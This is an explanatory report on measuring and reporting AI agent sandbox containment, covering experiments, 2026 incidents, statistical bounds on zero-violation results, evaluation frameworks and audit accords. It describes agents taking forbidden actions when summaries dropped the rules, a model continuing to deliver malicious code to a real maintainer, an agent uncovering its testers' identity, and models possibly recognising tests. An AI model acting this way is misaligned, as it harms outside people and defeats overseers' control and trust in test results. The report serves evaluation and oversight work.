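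Some actions will still be hard to classify. If the list permits "downloading tools", it may be unclear whether an agent is allowed to sign up for a free account to get a download. It seems best to have two people classify such actions separately, without knowing which model took them, and to publish how many they disagreed on.

### Hiding the rules from the agent and restoring them

A written scope also tells the agent what it may do. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the rules still apply but the agent can no longer see them. On long tasks, software can replace the record of earlier work with a summary to save space, and the summary may keep the goal but omit the prohibitions. In one task, the agent had to prepare a plan for restoring an earlier version of a live service, but needed approval to carry it out. The agent carried out the plan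 when the summary omitted that condition, while the same model asked for approval when the summary included it.

The study used five models and 16 domains of ordinary work, such as sorting email, paying refunds and managing databases. Every task had a permitted way to finish, and everything took place in a simulation. Ying and colleagues varied three factors:

- goal pressure, such as an approaching deadline
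- weakened constraints, meaning a summary without the prohibitions
- an unsafe opportunity, meaning a forbidden action that the agent could actually carry out

They counted an unauthorised action as a violation only if it changed the simulated environment, so they excluded forbidden actions that the agent considered but did not attempt, or that the system blocked.

| Domains | Agent could see the rules | Forbidden action available | Runs with a violation |
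|---|---|---|---|
| First six | yes | no | 0 of 300 |
| First six | no | no | 0 of 300 |
| First six | yes | yes | 28 of 300 (9.3%) |
| First six | no | yes | 165 of 300 (55%) |
| Ten others | no | yes | 155 of 250 (62%) |
| Ten others | yes | yes | 0 of 250 |

The zeros in the first two rows are true by definition, because an agent cannot commit a violation when no forbidden action is available. Goal pressure made less difference than the other two factors. It raised the share of runs with a violation from 14.5% to 17.7% across the first 1,200 runs, and from 49% to 61% in the runs where the rules were hidden and a forbidden action was available.

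The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the same tasks, tools and pressure. Restoring the constraints reduced the violation rate from 62% to zero. In four of the ten domains, agents working from summaries that kept the rules committed no violations in 100 runs, so the summaries were not harmful in themselves. Ying and colleagues contrast this with violations in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the rules. The 87% comes from reused runs in the four domains that already had the highest rates, so it does not independently confirm the 62%.

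Ying and colleagues say at one point that a violation requires the loss of constraints. The 28 violations in the third row are counterexamples, because those agents could see the rules. They also show that a series of runs without violations may not generalize. Zero violations in 250 runs gives an upper bound of 1.2% if the runs are independent, yet agents in the first six domains broke visible rules in 9.3% of runs. If the domain is the independent unit, the bound from the ten domains without violations is about 26%, which is easily compatible with the results from the other six.

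This experiment used the same definition of a violation regardless of what the agent could see. In AISI's July test, neither the agents' instructions nor the standard for counting violations included a written rule on internet use. The agents in that test also worked from summaries, one of which described real people as "personas".

Järviniemi and colleagues tried correcting that summary. They restarted Mythos 5 in a simulation from the point just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Adding the explicit rule made far more difference than adding the facts, but 3 in 25 is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. They note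 that operators would usually put such a rule in the original instructions, where it might work better.

Instructions are therefore a poor substitute for a barrier. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most evaluation work around 1 October. By then it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

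### An agent that found out who was testing it

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, describes the earlier test, which used an open-source agent called OpenClaw. At first the researchers blocked all outside network access except a route to the agent's language models, and asked the agent to find out how and why they had deployed it.

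The agent identified AISI and inferred the full name of an employee operating it. It also identified the cloud provider, worked out part of the internal architecture and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. The researchers tried to remove the clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways.

An agent can read a name inside its sandbox without changing or contacting anything outside, so the claim "no unpermitted external effects" can be true while the claim "the agent cannot learn who is testing it" is false. An information leak can also involve an external effect. In a later round, OpenClaw connected to outside services to get its information, and if AISI had not permitted those connections, they were also crossings.

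AISI gives two reasons to care about the information an agent can read. The agent could include that information in a request to an outside service it is allowed to contact. It may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Removing more clues may not solve the second problem, because an unusually empty environment is also a clue that it is a test.

In the follow-up to the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated exercises, while the later model Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs. If the 100 scenarios are counted as the independent units, the upper bound on Opus 5.5's rate is about 3%. But the later Claude models also recognised alignment tests much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore had the same difficulty and could not determine whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

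### Different instruments for effects and information

Testing a claim about outgoing effects requires a record made at the boundary or, as in Liu and colleagues' revocation test, at the receiving end. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a set of tests for agents, simulated email and calendar services outside the sandbox log every request they receive. This works when the tester runs the services, but in July the recipients were real companies and people, and AISI had to work with the code-hosting site GitHub to clean up and notify users.

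If a test permits some internet access, a list of the addresses the agent contacted is not enough to identify violations. An agent can download a tool from a public site and post malicious code to the same address, and a permitted request can contain an operator's name. The log therefore has to include what the agent sent, or the tester has to match each connection to the agent's transcript. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping both network records and transcripts, in enough detail to identify a violation promptly.

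A search like the one AISI ran is a better test for information leaks than a log. The developer lists the facts that the agent must not be able to learn, tells a capable agent to find out everything it can, and compares its answers with the list. One correct answer refutes the claim, unless it was a lucky guess. A traffic log doesn't record what an agent has read. A log of opened files is more useful, but it wouldn't show that the agent had worked out a name from several harmless details.

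A failed search is weaker evidence, because a better agent might succeed or this one might not have reported what it found. As a positive control, the developer can plant an invented fact that is about as hard to find as the real ones. The developer should also repeat the search with each new model, since a stronger one may infer more from the same clues.

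## What a containment report should contain and who checks it

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each reported their 2026 tests in a different format. AISI gave the number of runs for every model, OpenAI did not say in its first disclosure how many agents were involved, and Anthropic gave no run count for the claim about its own sandboxes. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a common way to describe such tests and a rule that limits what anyone may conclude from them. Most of their examples are robots, vehicles and industrial plants, but the framework also covers software agents.

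### Describing the test

Singh and colleagues treat a sandbox as an experiment with eight parts:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

The agent that repairs an accounting program, the example from the start, would fit as follows.

| Part | Meaning | Accounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| U | system under test | version 4.1 of the agent, with its tools |
| E | environment | the virtual machine and the faulty program |
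| B | boundary | the rule that blocks everything except the package server |
| C | conditions the tester can vary | tasks and instructions |
| M | measurement | the traffic log |
| I | means of intervening | a command that stops the virtual machine |
| A | preserved records | logs, settings and version numbers |
| R | residual risk | routes that nobody tested or watched |

Containment tests fit this scheme a little awkwardly. In the framework, the boundary limits the harm while the tester studies the AI. In a containment test, the tester also studies the boundary, so it belongs in U too. Changing a firewall rule creates a new system to test, just as changing the model does.

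A containment claim has two parts. The first is that the system had a certain property in this sandbox, over the tests the operators ran. The second extends that result to real use, but only as far as the stated assumptions allow. Singh and colleagues list six kinds of assumption: how closely the environment resembles the real one, which situations the tests covered, what the instruments could not detect, how much harm the test itself could do, whether the results carry over to real use, and who reviews the records.

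### The weakest necessary link

Singh and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim on fifteen dimensions in three groups. The core properties include observability (whether the instruments capture what matters), containment (whether the test can limit harm), reproducibility, control over the test conditions, and realistic surroundings. The second group, realism and integration, includes timing, networks, machine behaviour, the use of production hardware and software, evidence that simulated results hold in reality, and the ability to inject attacks and faults. The third group consists of scalability, openness to audit, and governance records. The remaining dimension is whether other tools can replay the same scenario.

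Each dimension gets one of five grades: strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear. Singh and colleagues avoid numerical scores because they would suggest more precision than the evidence usually supports. For a strong grade in containment, someone must have tested both the boundary and the means of intervening, and left records that others can review.

Let Rel(D) be the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for a claim D, and let e(d) be the grade on dimension d. The strongest conclusion that the evidence allows is

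L(D) = the lowest e(d) among all d in Rel(D),

with "unclear" counted as "absent". An average would let a strong grade make up for a weak one, but the minimum does not. If the weakest link is a log with gaps, doubling the number of runs leaves the limit where it was.

Their tool-use example concerns an agent that does well on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools. Its developer wants to conclude that the agent can safely use real accounts. With a fixed set of tasks and complete records, observability and reproducibility could both be strong. But the tests don't show that permission checks would limit what the agent does with a real account, so the evidence on containment is absent. If the tests also left out hostile instructions hidden in web pages and irreversible actions, the evidence on attacks and on transfer to real use is weak.

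The lowest grade is "absent", so the tests support no conclusion about real accounts, however many tasks the agent completed. They do support the narrower claim that the agent completed these tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox. Singh and colleagues used published descriptions of the tools to work out what such tests could show. They ran no new tests for this example.

The weakest-link rule's result depends almost entirely on which dimensions Rel(D) includes. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but where no technical standard settles the choice, two honest assessors could pick different sets and reach different limits. The rule also gives no probability, and a full set of strong grades does not prove a claim, because dimensions can fail in combination. Assessors can use the rule to judge whether a clean series bears on the claim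 at all, whereas an upper bound shows how much they can infer about similar tasks from a clean series of a given length.

An agent that falsifies its transcripts makes observability look better than it is. Under the formula, this wrongly raises the limit only if observability was the weakest necessary link. Observability will often be the weakest such link for the claim that nothing crossed the boundary during a particular series.

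### How developers report a zero now

Inderjeet Singh, first author of *AI Sandboxes*, later audited how eight AI developers report results of zero or close to zero. The audit, in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), looked for one such claim per developer in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. The claims concern dangerous abilities and harmful answers rather than containment, but in either case a result of zero needs to be reported with its denominator.

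| Developer | Result in the selected claim | What the denominator counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 of 10 | attempts at one task |
| Anthropic | 0 of 4 | tasks, with 30 attempts at each |
| Google DeepMind | 0 of 13 | challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each |
| Amazon, xAI, Meta, Microsoft | no usable count | not stated |
| Mistral AI | no suitable document found | not applicable |

The three counts use different units, although they look alike. Anthropic's four tasks give an upper bound of 53% on the share of such tasks that the model could solve within 30 attempts. Counting all 120 attempts as independent trials would lower the bound to 2.5% per attempt, but attempts at the same task are rarely independent. Microsoft reported 0% for one kind of harmful answer without giving a denominator or a rounding rule, so the result could be none in 50 or four in 1,000.

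Singh preferred the earliest suitable document from each developer, so the audit cannot show how common missing denominators are or whether a developer omits them elsewhere. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers a much larger collection of published results. Every agent benchmark record in it lacked both the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. Without the plan, a reader cannot tell whether the testers fixed the number of runs in advance or stopped when the result looked good.

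Companies' written policies are not much more specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. "Containment" there means securing a model against theft and copying itself out, which only partly overlaps with sandboxing.

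Stelling and colleagues graded companies on what they had promised in writing, so a company could be doing more or less than its score suggests. One criterion was proof that the containment measures are good enough to meet the company's own threshold. Amazon scored highest, with 50%, because it uses formal methods to verify some of its measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25% for testing theirs, and the other eight scored 10% or less. Another criterion was whether outsiders verify that the measures are good enough. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for this, and they scored 25% each.

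Newer ratings do not update these two scores. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, graded nine companies in six broad categories, such as risk assessment and governance. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Anthropic came first with a C+ and no company got an A in any category. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+. The evaluators also found that these four companies had weakened earlier safety commitments, and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quotes them calling this "moving the goalposts". The institute published its grades two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so they do not reflect the summer's containment failures.

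### An invented report

Everything in the following report is invented. It continues the example of the accounting agent, whose developer has now tested it on 40 tasks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version 4.1, with the tools, instructions and three-hour limit listed in an appendix |
| Claim | During a run and for one hour afterwards, the virtual machine opens no connection except the permitted ones |
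| Permitted effects | Downloads from the package server; requests to the internal time server |
| Criterion, fixed on 1 April | Upper bound below 10% at 95% confidence, counting tasks |
| Stopping rule, fixed on 1 April | 200 runs, five per task, in random order; stop early only after a confirmed crossing; do not repeat unmeasured runs |
| Dates of the runs | 6 April to 15 May |
| Instrument | Traffic log at the edge of the test network, including the content of requests; it does not record changes to files on the host machine |
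| Positive control | A deliberate connection to a test address before run 1 and after every 20 runs; the control after run 140 failed because the log's disk was full, and a repeat after the repair succeeded |
| Result | 0 crossings in 188 measured runs; runs 129 to 140 unmeasured |
| Upper bound | 7.2% counting tasks; 1.6% counting runs, if all runs were independent |
| Worst case | Crossings in 12 of 200 runs, if every unmeasured run had one |
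| Incidental contacts | Requests to the time server in all 188 measured runs |
| Blocked attempts | In three runs, the barrier stopped the agent from reaching a public code-hosting site |
| Outside check | None yet; the count is preliminary |
| Revisions | 18 May: "0 in 200". 22 May: corrected to 0 in 188, after an engineer compared the control results with the list of runs |

The two bounds come from the usual formula:

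1 − 0.05^(1/188) ≈ 1.6% and 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%.

The developer should report the 7.2% bound first, because five runs of one task may all have the same outcome. This bound requires at least one measured run of every task, and the random order helped ensure that. If the developer had finished each task before starting the next, the same fault would have lost all the runs of two tasks. The bound would have risen only to 7.6%, but the developer would have had no results for those two tasks.

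In the worst case, all 12 unmeasured runs contained a crossing, which would be 6% of the 200 planned runs. This is not an estimate, and there may be no reason to think it likely, but the exact claim "no crossing in 200 runs" is still unsettled because any of those 12 runs could have contained one. In the worst case, the upper bound on the crossing rate in future runs would be about 9.5% if every run were independent, and well above the developer's 10% limit if tasks were counted instead of runs. The series therefore meets the developer's criterion only if the unmeasured runs were much like the others.

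How to treat a gap in the log depends on why the log failed. If the disk filled up, the developer should find out what used the space before treating the gap as an accident, because an agent that opens thousands of connections can fill the disk of the machine that logs them.

The incidental contacts show when the fault began. The virtual machine requests the time from the time server in every run, so the log should never be empty, but those requests stop after run 128. Without these contacts, the developer would have had to discard every run since the last successful control, leaving 180 measured runs. The blocked attempts show that the agent tested the barrier at least three times, though they don't count as crossings. A series with no crossings and no blocked attempts might mean only that the agent never tried to leave.

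A press officer might summarise the report in one sentence: "In 200 tests, our agent never left its sandbox." This could even be true. But it counts 12 unmeasured runs as clean, covers changes to the host machine that the log could not record, and lets readers assume that it also applies to the next version. An accurate sentence is longer:

"Version 4.1 of our agent opened no unpermitted network connection in 188 measured runs on 40 tasks. Another 12 runs were unmeasured. The crossing rate on similar tasks could be as high as 7.2% (95% confidence)."

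The version number belongs in the summary because a clean result needs renewing for each model. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model saturated its public container-escape benchmark within two months of publication.

In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) proposes that operators also record more details before a run begins, including the agent's credentials, its network routes, the conditions for stopping it and the people responsible. The names of the people responsible seem especially worth adding after OpenAI's September crossing, when staff were unsure whether anyone should stop the run. Nobody has yet tested Raftari's proposal.

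By the weakest-link rule, the invented report supports its claim about the 188 runs quite well. The log covered every connection, and 180 of those runs fell between successful controls. For the other eight, runs 121 to 128, the time-server requests are the only evidence that the log was still working. The report gives much weaker support for connecting the agent to customers' systems, because the tasks gave the agent little reason to leave, nobody attacked the barrier deliberately, and the test network may not resemble a customer's. More runs of the same kind would not fix these weaknesses.

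### Who checks the report

So far, evaluators invited by the developer have usually done the outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting of this work as inconsistent. The documents that accompany new models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and include little about their methods. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies had committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and all twelve companies scored 0%.

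Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have since made broader promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord sets out four layers of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which is close to a containment claim.

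Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines that followed in December:

- **31 December 2026:** The companies form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- **31 January 2027:** The companies have minimum internal standards for their controls and aim to have the board committee review their compliance.

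A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to apply. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could each count crossings differently. The December statement refers to access "in unexpected ways", which an auditor cannot test until the company has written down what it expects, which it could do with a list of permitted effects.

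The accord has no legal force. Eastland adds in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. The main new elements are the dates and the board committee that receives the auditors' reports. None of these accounts mentions a duty to publish the reports.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November, goes further on publication. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better early warnings of serious incidents, including possible loss of control, and the developers among them agreed to ease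 evaluation by qualified independent experts. But the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

A standard format would help with the problem in Singh's audit, where three developers reported zeros in three different units. Companies often treat the route by which an agent crossed a boundary as sensitive, at least until someone has closed it. They can still publish the numbers of runs, unmeasured runs and crossings, which are hardly ever sensitive and don't require describing the route.

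An auditor who only reads a finished report adds little. Raftari argues that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records are complete, that nobody altered the logs and that the search would have found a problem. For the invented report, the auditor would first check the developer's list of runs for omissions by comparing it with an independent list, such as the billing records for the virtual machines. The auditor would then recount the connections from the raw traffic log and arrange an unannounced control.

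Sampling saves less work than one might expect, and for a series of only 188 runs the auditor should check every log. If the auditor checks the logs of 59 randomly chosen runs and finds no missed crossing, seven of the other runs could still contain one. A sample of this size would leave out all seven about 7% of the time.

### Publishing early or waiting

An outside check can take months. In the meantime, the developer must decide whether to publish a count that nobody else has examined.

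A developer who waits gives up the main benefit of Anthropic's early count, which let other laboratories and outsiders start asking questions sooner. Waiting can also become a habit, since a developer can always find one more thing to check.

Publishing early also has drawbacks, because people tend to remember the first number. The denominator in Moutesidis's pilot fell by one run and Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four, and many people who saw the first figures will never see the corrections. An early count of zero is particularly risky if a company uses it to justify releasing a product.

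It seems best to publish confirmed crossings early and to hold clean results until they have been checked. A confirmed crossing makes the exact claim false whatever the rest of the search finds, and the people affected may need to protect themselves. There is little reason to withhold that news for longer than it takes to warn them and close the route. With a clean result, later checks can still change both of its numbers, and hardly anyone urgently needs to know that nothing happened.

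This rule would temporarily distort the public record, since failures would appear before successes. It would also let a developer quietly drop a series by never finishing the checks. Both problems shrink if the developer announces each series before it starts, with the planned number of runs and a date for the result, so that outsiders can see which results are missing.

Some developers will have to publish a zero count before it has been checked anyway, for instance if a customer or regulator asks for it. They can call it preliminary, list the remaining checks, and give a date for the next revision. In the invented report, "0 in 200" was published on 18 May without any of this information. Anyone who approved the agent based on that figure before 22 May relied on 12 runs that nobody had measured.
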